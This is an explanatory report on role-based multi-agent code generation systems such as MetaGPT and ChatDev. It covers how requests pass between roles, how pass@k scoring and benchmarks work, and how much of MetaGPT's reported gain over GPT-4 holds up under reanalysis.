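# Role-staged code generation in MetaGPT-style multi-agent systems: how it works, how much it helps and where it fails

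## What staged, role-based code generation is

In staged, role-based code generation, several copies of a language model divide the work of producing software much as a software company would. One copy writes down what the user wants, another designs the program, another writes the code and another tests it. Each passes its result to the next, usually as a document. The best-known example is MetaGPT (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023). In this report, a staged system is any code generator in which different roles carry out the steps of development in a set order. The two simpler alternatives are direct prompting, in which one call to a model turns the task description directly into code, and a single coding agent, in which one model plans, writes, runs and repairs code in one continuous context.

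### One model, several roles

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It cannot by itself run a program or recall anything outside the text in its context. An agent is a language model with added components that make up for these limits. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists four: planning, which breaks a task into smaller goals; memory, which includes both the text in the model's context and an outside store the agent can search; tools, such as a compiler; and reflection, in which the model examines and corrects its own output. Few systems have all four in full. Some agents in the early staged systems are little more than a model with standing instructions.

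The agents can all run on the same model, with no separate training for each role. The system's builder writes a role prompt for each agent, which goes to the model ahead of the task. Because the model continues the text it is given, different role prompts lead it to produce different work. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (Shafin, Rafi and colleagues, 2025) uses one template for every role, including the requirement engineer and the tester. The template has six slots: the role's name, its task, the document it must produce, an example of the format, detailed instructions, and the material from earlier stages.

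In *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether giving GPT-3.5 roles works better than plainly telling it to "analyse, then code, then test". On 160 short Python problems, the model solved 64.4% with role instructions, 60.0% with the same instructions minus the role-playing, and 58.1% with four worked examples instead of instructions. The researchers suggest that a role narrows the range of likely responses and so calls up ability the model already has. The difference between instructions with and without roles was only seven problems, on one old model, so it is weak evidence that role-playing itself helps.

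The larger change is in what each agent has to work with. Shafin and colleagues set out their prompts in enough detail to follow this role by role:

| Role | What the role receives | What the role writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement engineer | The user's task description | Requirements document |
| Architect | Requirements document | Design document |
| Developer | Design document | Code |
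| Tester | The user's task description | Test cases, then a test script |
| Developer, repairing | Test report and original code | Revised code |

The developer has a narrower job and less to read, but its prompt does not contain the user's own words. If the requirement engineer leaves out a condition, the developer can learn of it only from another role's comments on the code or from a failing test. Leaving out the user's request is a design choice. In the self-collaboration system, every role's instructions include the request, and all roles exchange results through a shared "blackboard". MetaGPT takes an intermediate approach, in which documents go into a common pool and each role picks out the kinds that concern it.

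### The waterfall sequence and Royce's warning

The order of the stages comes from the waterfall model, in which a software project moves through requirements, design, coding and testing, and each step builds on the documents from the one before. The source usually cited for the model is Winston Royce's 1970 conference paper, *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems*, which draws on his nine years of work, mostly on software for spacecraft missions. Royce called the sequence "the simpler method", not a waterfall. According to the online essay *The Waterfall Model*, many people who cited the paper did not read it.

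Royce lays out seven steps (system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing, operations) and hopes to confine feedback to neighbouring steps, but warns that carrying out the scheme this way is "risky and invites failure". The risk arises because testing comes near the end and is the first point at which anyone observes the program's speed and use of storage instead of analysing them. If these turn out to be unacceptable, a patch to the code will not fix them. The design has to change, and often the requirements behind it, which sends the project back to the start and may cause it to overrun its schedule or budget by as much as 100%.

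Royce still considered the approach "fundamentally sound" and proposed five additions to fix it: a preliminary program design before analysis, much more documentation, a pilot version before the real one, carefully planned testing, and formal customer involvement at several points after the requirements are set.

Staged code generators adopted some of Royce's recommendations. They produce plenty of documents and often give testing to a role that did not write the code. But Dong and colleagues present their virtual team's ability to work without human intervention as a strength, whereas Royce thought it risky to let the contractor work without the customer between requirements and delivery. The feedback loops also tend to be short. In MetaGPT, the engineer role runs its code and repairs it, with at most three retries. The loop that Hong and colleagues describe changes the code but does not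 send the requirements or design back for revision, which is close to the confined iteration that Royce expected to fail.

In the 1970 paper, Royce also wrote that analysis and coding are enough for a small program that its own builders will operate. He argued that further steps raise the cost and contribute less directly to the product than those two do. His case for adding them was about large systems, but many of the tasks on which researchers have tried staged generators are a dozen lines long.

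### The 2023 systems and the case for splitting

Three papers published within about four months set the pattern. The self-collaboration paper, from a group at Peking University, appeared in April 2023. It uses ChatGPT to play an analyst, a coder and a tester, who reads the code, imagines the tests and writes a report without running anything. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) followed in July. It divides the work into design, coding and testing, and has two agents discuss each subtask until they agree. MetaGPT, in August, used five roles (product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality assurance engineer) and a fixed format for what each hands over. Its term for this arrangement is a standard operating procedure, or SOP. The approach spread quickly. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 academic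 and industry studies of multi-agent code generation and sorted the reasons for adopting it into nine categories.

Dong and colleagues base the original argument on human teamwork. They reason that a complex task becomes manageable once an analyst has split it into easily solvable parts, and that a second team member will catch errors and misreadings that the first one missed. A prompt with one job should also steer a language model better than a prompt with four, since the model's output depends heavily on the text before it. Qian and colleagues similarly limit the text that agents receive. ChatDev passes only the agreed solution from one phase to the next, not the conversation that led to it, so that later agents don't have to process too much old discussion.

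The intermediate documents also let a person read the design before any code exists, or trace a fault in the program back to the step where it arose. With direct prompting, the program is the only thing to inspect.

MetaGPT and ChatDev take different approaches to conversation between agents. Hong and colleagues, who developed MetaGPT, regard free conversation between models as a source of error. They give the example of a product manager and an architect exchanging greetings and asking about lunch, and they compare a chain of chatting agents to the telephone game, in which a message changes as it is passed along. They therefore make each role fill in a structured document. Qian and colleagues use conversation in ChatDev to reduce errors. Before answering, the agent doing the work asks its partner for missing details, such as the exact name of a software library. Both positions are plausible,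 but a format that leaves no room for questions has a clear drawback when the document is incomplete.

The analogy with human teams is limited. Companies divide labour partly because no employee has every skill or enough hours, but in these systems one model commonly plays every role, with the same knowledge and blind spots. Any gain therefore has to come from the focused prompt, the second look at the work or the additional attempts. Each handoff can also lose information that the next role cannot recover.

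### How code generators are scored

Comparing a generated program with a reference solution word by word does not work well, because two programs can look quite different and behave identically. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore ran the code: a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Their measure, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k generated programs is correct. For each problem the model writes n programs, of which c pass, and

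pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain only failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and three of them pass. For k = 1, the score is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3, the proportion that passed. For k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs, and 21 of them consist of two failures, so the score is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. If all ten programs fail on a second problem, that problem scores 0, and the average pass@2 over the two problems is about 0.27. Chen and colleagues count combinations to avoid bias. They show that calculating the score from the pass rate alone, here 1 − (1 − 0.3)² = 0.51, gives an estimate that is too low on average.

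The score depends heavily on k. Codex, the OpenAI model that the 2021 paper introduced, solved 28.8% of the paper's problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Papers on staged systems mostly report pass@1, since a user normally wants one program. But a staged system may criticize and repair its program several times before it submits the final version, so a pass@1 comparison with direct prompting can compare the result of many model calls with the result of one.

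Three collections of problems recur in this literature:

- HumanEval, from the same 2021 paper, consists of 164 hand-written Python problems, each asking for one function from its signature and a short description, with 7.7 tests on average.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, has 974 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each and a hand-checked subset of a little over 420.
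- ClassEval, by Du, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ClassEval*, asks for 100 complete Python classes (a class is a group of functions, called methods, that share data), with 33.1 tests each on average.

HumanEval and MBPP are poor tests of whether a system can write whole programs. Their reference solutions average 11.5 and 6.8 lines, respectively, and each function stands alone, whereas Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 30% of the methods in open-source projects were independent of other code. HumanEval problems also give the function's name, its inputs and often sample results, so most of the requirements and design work is already done. A product manager or architect agent has almost nothing to add, so a good score is little evidence of how well either role works. ClassEval does test whether methods work together, but it also supplies a class skeleton with every method's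 signature.

Later benchmarks show that models do much worse on whole classes than on single functions. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *ClassEval-Pro* that frontier models exceed 90% on HumanEval and MBPP. On their own 300 classes, which typically run to more than a hundred lines, the best of five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 45.6% pass@1. They examined 500 failures by hand and traced most to faulty logic or to methods that did not work together. They also tested ways of dividing the work. When a model wrote each method without seeing the others and a script combined them, pass@1 fell as low as 1.3%. When it wrote the methods in order of dependency, starting with the basic ones, the weaker models gained up to 9.4 percentage points over writing the whole class at once. These tests divided a class into methods, not a team into roles, but they suggest that splitting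 the work can help if each step can see the earlier work and can badly hurt results otherwise.

Classes from real projects are even harder to generate correctly. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) tested seven models, which achieved 84–89% correctness on synthetic class tasks but 25–34% on classes from open-source repositories.

Pass@k is mostly unusable for complete applications because, as Qian and colleagues point out, writing tests for software with complex interfaces and constant user input is often impractical. They instead measured how many programs contained no placeholder code, how many ran, and how similar the code was to the request after a model converted both into numerical vectors. Hong and colleagues had people rate how well each program ran from 1 to 4. A program can score well on all of these measures without doing what the user asked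 for.

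## How a request passes through the roles to become a program

In MetaGPT, five roles turn a user's request, which may be one sentence long, into a folder of code files. Hong and colleagues give each role a name, a goal, constraints and skills. For instance, the product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code. The roles work one after another, and each writes its output in a set format.

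| Role | What it works from | What it writes | Who uses the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product manager | The user's request | Product requirements document (PRD) | Architect, engineer |
| Architect | PRD | System design | Project manager, engineer |
| Project manager | System design | Task list | Engineer |
| Engineer | Task list, system design, PRD | Code, one file at a time | QA engineer, user |
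| QA (quality assurance) engineer | Code | Unit tests | QA engineer, to find and fix bugs |

When Hong and colleagues ran a version of MetaGPT with GPT-4 on 70 software tasks, it produced more documentation than code, averaging 240 lines of documents and 192 lines of code per task. The model's input also contained about four times as many tokens as its output, since each call includes the role's instructions and the material the role works from.

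An appendix to the MetaGPT paper reproduces documents from an example project, which show what each role decides and what it leaves to the next. The user asks for a program for drawing images, but the product manager's document describes a colour meter, a tool that shows the red, green and blue (RGB) values of a point on the screen. Hong and colleagues do not comment on this mismatch.

### The requirements document

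The product manager turns the user's request into a product requirements document (PRD), which is the first breakdown of the request into functions. The PRD contains product goals, a comparison with competing products, user stories (one-sentence accounts of what a user wants to do and why), and a requirement pool (a list of what the program must do). The architect designs from the PRD, and the engineer can consult it later.

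The PRD begins with a heading for the original requirements, which is where the user's own wording ought to survive. In the example, the user wanted a Python program "such that you can draw an image with it". Under the heading, however, is "a Python3 GUI color meter that outputs the RGB values when it moves". (A GUI, or graphical user interface, is a program's windows and buttons.)

Everything after that is based on the colour meter. The goals are ease of use, accurate values and real-time updates, and the competitive analysis covers five existing colour pickers. The accompanying chart is titled "Reach and engagement of campaigns", which has nothing to do with colour meters or drawing and is probably left over from a template.

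The PRD specifies that the program displays the RGB values of colours anywhere on the screen and updates the display as the user moves the meter. It doesn't specify whether moving the meter means dragging a small window across the screen or simply moving the mouse. One user story also mentions selecting a colour, which could mean clicking on it or only pointing at it.

A PRD can follow the structured format and still describe the wrong product. This one has its headings filled in and its parts agree with one another, so an architect that works only from it cannot detect the error.

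### The design and the task list

The architect decides how to build what the PRD describes. Its design covers the technical approach, including which software libraries to use, and lists the program's files. It also defines the data structures and interfaces, meaning the names of the classes and methods and what each takes and returns. The design includes a call sequence, which shows which parts of the program call which others and in what order.

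The interfaces and the call sequence matter because the engineer writes the files separately. If one file calls a method `get_color` but another file defines it as `read_color`, the program will crash. Hong and colleagues argue that with the names fixed in advance, the engineer needs only basic programming skills to fill in each file.

For the colour meter, the architect resolves the PRD's ambiguity about movement by having the program read the pixel under the mouse cursor. The program captures screen pixels with Pillow, an image library, and shows their values with Tkinter, Python's standard library for windows and buttons. A separate thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program, keeps the values up to date. The design lists four files, `main.py`, `color_picker.py`, `gui.py` and `tests.py`. Its written part doesn't specify how often to read the pixel or what the program should do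 if the operating system blocks screen capture.

The architect's form ends with a heading for anything unclear, which is sensible because it prompts the architect to look for gaps before anyone writes code. In the example, the entry is "The requirement is clear to me." But the sequence Hong and colleagues describe has no step in which the product manager or the user answers such an entry. A model that has just produced a complete design will also probably not report that it guessed.

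The project manager then works out the purpose of each code file in the design and makes each file a separate task for an engineer. The colour meter's four files would become four tasks. Unlike the architect, the project manager mostly rearranges existing decisions, so any mistake in the file list passes into the task list.

### The code and its tests

The engineer takes the tasks one file at a time, writes the code from the PRD and the design, and then goes through a loop that Hong and colleagues call executable feedback. They added the loop because agents in earlier versions reviewed the code without running it and missed errors.

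In this loop, the engineer writes and runs unit tests, which are short programs that call one part of the code and check the result. If the tests pass, it moves on to the next task. If they fail, it reviews the messages in its memory, compares the code with the PRD, the design and the other code files, repairs the code and runs the tests again, for up to three retries. Hong and colleagues report that the loop added 4.2 percentage points to MetaGPT's pass@1 on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP.

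Running the code gives the engineer information it cannot get by rereading, such as the line where the program crashed. But the engineer writes the tests as well as the code, so a misreading of the requirements can end up in both. The loop also stops after the third retry even if the tests still fail, so the final code can be faulty.

The appendix reproduces one of the engineer's files, `color_picker.py`. It defines a class, `ColorPicker`, with a button labelled "Color". Pressing the button opens Tkinter's standard window for choosing a colour. The program stores the user's choice as a colour name or a hexadecimal code, not the three numbers a user would expect from a colour meter. Nothing in this file reads the screen, follows the mouse or uses Pillow.

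This file fits the user's request better than the PRD. A drawing program needs a button for choosing the pen colour, and black, the file's starting value, is a natural default. The captions to the appendix's diagrams also call the program a "Drawing App". The most likely explanation is that the appendix combines documents from two different runs, in which case the product manager may have made no mistake. Alternatively, the product manager may have misread the request and the engineer may then have departed from the design.

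The example is therefore poor evidence of how often MetaGPT goes wrong, but it shows what a person should check in such documents. A reader could have found the mismatch in a few seconds by comparing the PRD's first heading with the request, or in a few minutes by comparing each file with the technical approach in the design.

The QA engineer receives the code and writes further unit tests, which it uses to find and fix bugs. The test file in the appendix is named `test.py`, although the design lists `tests.py`. Its two tests check that a new `ColorPicker` starts with black and that a new colour assigned to it reads back unchanged.

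Neither test can run as printed. The line that would import the `ColorPicker` class from another file begins with a hash sign, so Python ignores it as a comment. The set-up step before each test tries to create a `ColorPicker` and would fail with an error about an undefined name.

In the comment just above the inactive import, the QA engineer suggests moving the class to another file, perhaps one called `color_picker.py`. But the design already included that file, and the engineer had put the class in it. The QA engineer evidently had the class's code, since the tests use its methods correctly, but it wrote as if the location were unknown. Either the handoff left out the location or the model overlooked it. A system's builder can guard against both by attaching the file path to every piece of code and running each test file before accepting it, since an undefined name causes a failure at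 once.

Restoring the import would make the tests run, but they would still be of little use for a colour meter because they check what the engineer wrote rather than what the PRD requires. Both tests concern a stored value, so a `ColorPicker` that never reads a pixel from the screen would pass them.

### How documents reach the right role

MetaGPT's roles publish their documents in the shared message pool instead of sending them to one another. Hong and colleagues chose this arrangement because several roles need the same material. For instance, the architect and the engineer both use the PRD. With one-to-one messages, each would have to ask the product manager for it and wait for a reply.

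Each role receives only the kinds of document it subscribes to, because reading everything in the pool would overload the agents with irrelevant text. The architect subscribes mainly to PRDs and can ignore the QA engineer's output. A role starts work only when all the documents it depends on are in the pool.

This rule sets the order of the stages. When the user's request arrives, only the product manager has everything it needs. The architect can start once the PRD is published, and the project manager can start once the design is published. The engineer can see the PRD early on but has to wait for the design and the task list.

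The rule concerns only whether a document exists, so a PRD for the wrong program starts the architect just as a correct one does, and the error spreads to every role that depends on the PRD. Subscriptions can make this worse by keeping out the text that would reveal the mistake. If the architect also subscribed to the user's original request, it could check the PRD against it. The request is usually short, so including it in every role's input adds little text.

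The documents are also hard for a person to use as checkpoints. Hong and colleagues list as a limitation of MetaGPT that users have difficulty interrupting a working agent or starting a run from a chosen point. A user who sees that the PRD is wrong can stop the whole run, but may then have to start over instead of correcting the PRD and continuing from there.

Hong and colleagues also experimented with letting the agents learn from earlier projects. Before a new project, each agent reviews feedback from previous ones and rewrites the constraints in its own prompt. It does not change the format of the documents. For example, an agent could learn to be more careful about imports, but it could not add a field for file paths to the document it receives.

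### Documents or dialogue

The main alternative to filling in forms is to have the agents talk to each other. In ChatDev, Qian and colleagues divide development into five subtasks: design, writing the code, completing it, reviewing it and testing it. Two agents work on each subtask, an instructor that gives directions and an assistant that carries them out. In code review, for example, a reviewer points out problems and a programmer revises the code.

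Two agents in conversation may swap roles, repeat the same instruction or send replies that contain no real work. To prevent this, ChatDev gives both agents detailed prompts covering their roles, the goal of the subtask, how to communicate and when to stop. When the two agree, the assistant puts a fixed marker in front of its answer so that the system can find it. A subtask ends after two revisions that leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds of conversation.

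Within a phase, the agents keep the whole conversation in memory. The first prompt of each new phase contains only the agreed solutions from all earlier phases and the instructions for the new one. The programmer therefore never sees a requirement that was discussed in an earlier phase but left out of the agreed solution.

ChatDev therefore also relies on written results between phases. It differs from MetaGPT mainly in letting agents ask questions within a phase, which Qian and colleagues call communicative dehallucination. They use "hallucination" to mean code that is incomplete, does not run or does not meet the requirements, and they attribute much of it to vague instructions.

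Normally, the instructor gives an instruction and the assistant replies with a solution. With communicative dehallucination, the assistant asks for more detail before it replies. For example, if the instructor tells the programmer to fix a missing dependency, the programmer asks for the exact name of the library and the class it needs, and changes the code only after the instructor supplies them. Each exchange deals with one specific problem, so a program with several problems needs several rounds.

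When Qian and colleagues switched this mechanism off in ChatDev, using GPT-3.5, the share of programs without placeholder code fell from 56% to 47%, and the share that ran fell from 88% to 84%. The questions seem to help somewhat more with finishing code than with making it run.

Many of the problems ChatDev's agents deal with are simple omissions. Methods the programmer had not yet written accounted for about 35% of the discussion in code reviews. In testing, where the agents receive error messages from running the program, the most common error was a missing module (about 46%), followed by undefined names and failed imports (about 15% each). The fault in MetaGPT's printed test file belongs to this group. Running the program and discussing the error message is a good way to find such faults.

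Conversation between agents helps less when the user's request is vague. ChatDev uses communicative dehallucination while completing, reviewing and testing the code, but not during design, when the agents decide what the program should do. The agent that answers the questions is also a language model, so it can look up a detail in the text it has or supply general knowledge about a library, but it has no access to what the user wanted beyond what the request says. As their developers describe them, neither ChatDev nor MetaGPT has its agents ask the user such questions.

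Whoever writes the role prompts makes some product decisions in place of the user, perhaps without intending to. Qian and colleagues found that a programmer agent wrote programs with graphical interfaces when its role prompt included a preference for them. Without the role description, the same model wrote programs that ran only from the command line.

Because the roles exchange documents, the engineer and the architect can both consult the same PRD, a person can read it without going through a long conversation, and ordinary software can check that no section is missing. Hong and colleagues also claim that MetaGPT's documents contain all the information the next role needs. In their appendix, however, the QA engineer apparently could not identify the file it was testing, which makes the claim hard to accept.

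The argument for dialogue is that nobody designing a form can predict every question. An engineer may discover only halfway through a file that the design is missing something. Qian and colleagues criticise MetaGPT on this ground because its agents follow instructions that people wrote in advance, whereas ChatDev's agents can propose changes and refine them together.

Experiments have not settled whether agents work better communicating through documents or dialogue, because each group's tests favour its own system. Qian and colleagues tested both systems with GPT-3.5 and found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. In Hong and colleagues' tests, MetaGPT received much higher human ratings than ChatDev. The systems also differ in their roles, prompts and ways of running code, so neither comparison isolates the effect of how the agents communicate.

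The two papers agree that MetaGPT used more tokens per project than ChatDev. In Qian and colleagues' tests, MetaGPT averaged 29,279 tokens and ChatDev 22,949. Long documents that several roles have to read can evidently use more tokens than a short conversation between two agents.

A builder can combine approaches within one system. The architect's design in MetaGPT already has a heading for unclear points. The architect could send each entry under it back to the product manager, or to the user if the PRD has no answer, and pause the design until a reply arrives. The system would then keep its documents and gain a way to correct them.

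### A smaller team with a shared view

In the three-role self-collaboration system, the analyst's plan stays at a high level and leaves the details of the code to the coder. The tester's report covers how easy the program is to read and maintain as well as whether it works. Dong and colleagues express what each role does in a formula:

output of stage t = the text s that maximizes P(s | earlier outputs, role instructions, x)

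Here x is the user's request, and P is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text given everything after the vertical bar. Each agent writes a likely continuation of a prompt that contains all three inputs. Because every prompt includes the request, the coder can still find a condition that the analyst's plan leaves out.

The coder and the tester then go back and forth until the tester finds no more problems or they reach a set limit on the number of exchanges. The tester predicts how the code would behave instead of running it, so it can miss an error and approve a faulty program, which ends the loop.

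### Processes made for each task

MetaGPT, ChatDev and self-collaboration all follow an order of work that a person chose beforehand. Other researchers' test-first and Scrum versions also apply one process to every task, although a snake game and a customer database may need different steps. *Think-on-Process* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to draw up a separate sequence of phases for each task, which ChatDev then carries out.

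The model receives the user's task, an explanation of the available phases, some example sequences and the required output format. It might reply with "design → coding → testing", or with a longer sequence that includes a design review and a user manual. ChatDev's agents then work through the phases, and the run counts as a success if the software compiles. The system records how often it has tried each sequence and how often the resulting software compiled.

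Left to invent a process, the model makes mistakes. Some of its sequences put testing before coding. Others contained phases such as "UsernameSet" and "EmailSet", which were not among the available phases and have no meaning as steps of software development. To find out which sequences deserve to be kept, Lin and colleagues retry some of them, choosing those with the highest value of

score = 1 − Q/n + C × √(ln N / n)

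where n is the number of times the system has tried the sequence, Q is the number of those attempts that compiled, N is the total number of attempts for all sequences, and C is a constant, here 1. The first part, 1 − Q/n, is the failure rate. The second part is larger for sequences with few attempts. The formula therefore gives another chance to sequences that may have failed through bad luck and to those about which the system knows little.

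In Lin and colleagues' illustrative records, "coding → testing" compiled in 6 of 14 attempts and "design → coding → testing" in 13 of 21. If these were the only two sequences, N would be 35, and their scores would be about 1.08 and 0.79. The system would retry "coding → testing" first because it has a higher failure rate and fewer attempts.

The system then discards sequences with a success rate below 30%. An algorithm combines the rest into a flowchart that shows which phases can follow which and where the process can branch. The system converts the flowchart into sentences and adds them to the prompt for later tasks, so the model can draw on earlier projects without being modified.

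With GPT-3.5, adding this description raised the success rate for games from 30% to 67% and for educational software from 18% to 46%. With GPT-4, success rates in all five categories were at most 56% without the description and between 78% and 85% with it. These are large gains, but software counted as a success if it compiled, even if it wasn't what the user had asked for.

Lin and colleagues compared processes generated with and without the description. They did not compare either kind with ChatDev's usual fixed process, so the experiment does not answer the main question of whether a process made for each task is better than one process for all. After filtering, the flowchart contained exactly the 14 phases that the researchers had explained to the model, though it still allowed different routes through them. Much of the improvement may have come from teaching the model to use only those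 phases.

In Think-on-Process, the sequence of steps is complete before the agents start work, so they cannot add a step when they discover a new problem. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) presents LATTE, a system that allows this. A lead agent divides the job into subtasks and records which ones depend on others. Worker agents carry out the subtasks and can propose new ones as they go. A subtask becomes available when everything it depends on is finished, much as a MetaGPT role waits for its inputs. In LATTE, however, the subtasks and dependencies can change during the run, and several workers can start at once if several subtasks are ready.

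The lead can also reassign a stuck worker's subtask or order a check of work that looks doubtful. It reassigned work in 36% of runs and ordered checks in 19%. The runs with checks tended to be the difficult ones, which suggests that the lead could tell to some extent where checking was worthwhile.

Mieczkowski and colleagues compared LATTE with a MetaGPT-style team of five roles on three tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They also tested a version of LATTE in which the agents could not change the plan once work had begun. The table gives accuracy averaged over the two models.

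| Task | MetaGPT-style team | LATTE with a fixed plan | LATTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing an unfamiliar dataset | 75% | 88% | 96% |
| Repairing bugs in an existing program | 32% | 44% | 100% |
| Extending a library with specified functions | 6% | 40% | 40% |

The more informative comparison is between the two versions of LATTE, which differ mainly in whether the plan can change. Being able to revise the plan made a very large difference in debugging, where fixing one fault often reveals another. It did not affect accuracy in the library task, where the agents knew all the required functions at the start. A fixed process is therefore less of a handicap when the work is predictable.

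The MetaGPT-style team's low scores are harder to interpret because none of the tasks involved turning a user's short request into a new program, which is what MetaGPT's roles are for. A product manager has little to contribute to repairing a signal-processing library that already has a test suite. Even so, the scores are a reason not to use the five roles for every kind of programming work.

Flexible planning adds overhead because the lead has to draw up the first set of subtasks before any work begins. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that this overhead may outweigh the benefits on short or simple tasks, since a single agent would be enough.

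## What MetaGPT's own experiments measured

In 2023, Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT on short Python functions, which they checked automatically, and on small applications, which people ran and rated. MetaGPT scored higher than every system they compared it with. On the short functions, however, most of its lead over GPT-4 came from the low score they used for GPT-4. The applications suit a staged system much better, but they compared systems on only seven application tasks and tested the effect of removing roles on only two.

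### Short functions

Running on GPT-4, MetaGPT scored 85.9% pass@1 on HumanEval and 87.7% on a set of 427 MBPP problems. Without executable feedback, the step that runs and repairs the code, it scored 81.7% and 82.3%. The step therefore added 4.2 and 5.4 points, or about 7 and 23 more problems solved.

The comparison included older code models such as Codex and AlphaCode. MetaGPT's lead over these is little evidence that roles help, because MetaGPT ran on GPT-4, a much stronger model. The informative comparison is with GPT-4 alone. Hong and colleagues used OpenAI's published HumanEval score for GPT-4, which was 67%. MetaGPT scored 85.9%, or 18.9 points higher. In their conference slides, Hong and colleagues present this as a 28.2% relative improvement (85.9 / 67 = 1.282).

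An appendix to the MetaGPT paper shows that 67% was too low. The researchers gave the HumanEval problems to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with no other roles involved. They tried three ways of doing this and ran each five times.

| How they used GPT-4 | Average pass@1 | Lowest and highest run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem only | 72.4% | 70.7%, 73.8% |
| Problem only, then extracting the code from the reply | 81.2% | 78.7%, 82.9% |
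| Problem plus an instruction to reply only in Python | 80.0% | 78.0%, 81.7% |

Extracting the code makes such a difference because a chat model often puts a sentence of explanation before or after its program. If the scoring script runs the whole reply, Python fails on the English text and a correct function is marked as failed. A simple text search can extract the code without another call to the model. The weaker GPT-3.5 was more sensitive to its instructions. Telling it to reply only in Python raised its average from 35.7% to 57.7%, a bigger gain than MetaGPT's headline improvement over GPT-4.

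With these figures, it is possible to split MetaGPT's 18.9-point lead into three parts:

85.9 − 67.0 = (81.2 − 67.0) + (81.7 − 81.2) + (85.9 − 81.7)

18.9 = 14.2 + 0.5 + 4.2

A single GPT-4 call with the code extracted scored 14.2 points higher than the 67% OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023. None of that gain came from MetaGPT, and some of it may come from changes to GPT-4 itself. MetaGPT's roles and documents added 0.5 points before any code was run, and executable feedback added another 4.2. Running the code therefore accounts for about nine tenths of MetaGPT's lead over the single call.

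Half a point is less than one of HumanEval's 164 problems. The five GPT-4 runs with code extraction varied by more than four points; one beat MetaGPT's 81.7% and two equalled it. These results show no sign that the roles helped. The calculation assumes that MetaGPT ran on a version of GPT-4 about as good as the June one. If it used a weaker version, the roles may have contributed more.

Hong and colleagues kept 67% as their GPT-4 baseline because it was the accepted figure, but published scores varied widely. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists both 67% and 82% for GPT-4. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) measured 88.4% with one GPT-4 call per problem, higher than MetaGPT scored with all its roles and repairs. The prompts and perhaps the model versions differed, so this doesn't mean that MetaGPT made GPT-4 worse. But with so much variation, a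 single published score is a poor basis for measuring an improvement of a few points.

HumanEval's own tests also cast doubt on these results because they miss some faulty programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* introduced a stricter version, HumanEval+, with an average of 764 tests per problem instead of 9.6. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 20 of the programs that had passed were faulty. By comparison, running its code let MetaGPT solve seven more problems, and some of those solutions might also fail stricter tests. The reference solutions to 18 of the 164 problems had defects too. One, which checks whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because of missing brackets, and the original tests missed the mistake.

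HumanEval gives the product manager and architect very little to do, so these results don't show that roles are useless for larger programs. The GPT-4 reruns covered only HumanEval, so the same calculation isn't possible for MBPP.

The natural control would have been GPT-4 with executable feedback and no other roles. If the feedback had added the same 4.2 points to GPT-4's 81.2%, the score would have been 85.4%, half a point below MetaGPT's. In Reflexion, a similar method that already existed, a model tests its own program, writes down what went wrong and tries again. The 2023 survey reports that Reflexion scored 91% on HumanEval with GPT-4. Hong and colleagues cite Reflexion but leave it out of the comparison in which they call MetaGPT's scores a new state of the art.

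These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Meta-Agent* (2026) reports 96.0% on HumanEval with GPT-4o mini, a small model, using a system that designs a new team of agents for each task.

### Small applications

To test more realistic work, Hong and colleagues built SoftwareDev, a set of 70 tasks that includes small games, image processing and data visualisation. Some requests are a few words long, such as "Create a snake game." Others describe the screens, the data to store and the libraries to use. Unlike a HumanEval problem, a request for a game leaves the product manager and architect with many decisions, including the rules, the controls and how to divide the code into files.

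The researchers compared MetaGPT with other systems on seven of these tasks: five games, a spreadsheet viewer and a customer database. They rated each program's "executability" from 1 to 4, where 1 means it does not work, 2 means it runs imperfectly, 3 means it is nearly perfect and 4 means it is flawless. They also counted human fixes, which are corrections a person makes to the code, such as repairing a failed import or a wrong class name. Each fix typically covers up to three lines.

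| Average per program | ChatDev | MetaGPT without executable feedback | MetaGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executability (1 to 4) | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Human fixes | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Tokens used | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |
| Tokens per line of code | 248.9 | 126.5 | 124.3 |

Here MetaGPT was rated well above ChatDev even without executable feedback, so something other than running the code must explain most of the difference. The comparison can't show whether it was the documents.

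Executable feedback raised the rating by only 0.08, less than one point on one of seven tasks, but it cut human fixes by almost two thirds. The rating probably changed so little because people rated the programs after repairing them. In the paper's results for individual tasks, several programs that needed a fix for a crash or a missing module still received a 4. A rating of 3.75 therefore doesn't mean the programs worked nearly perfectly as delivered. The number of fixes matters more to users who can't program, because a program that needs even one fix is unusable until somebody repairs it.

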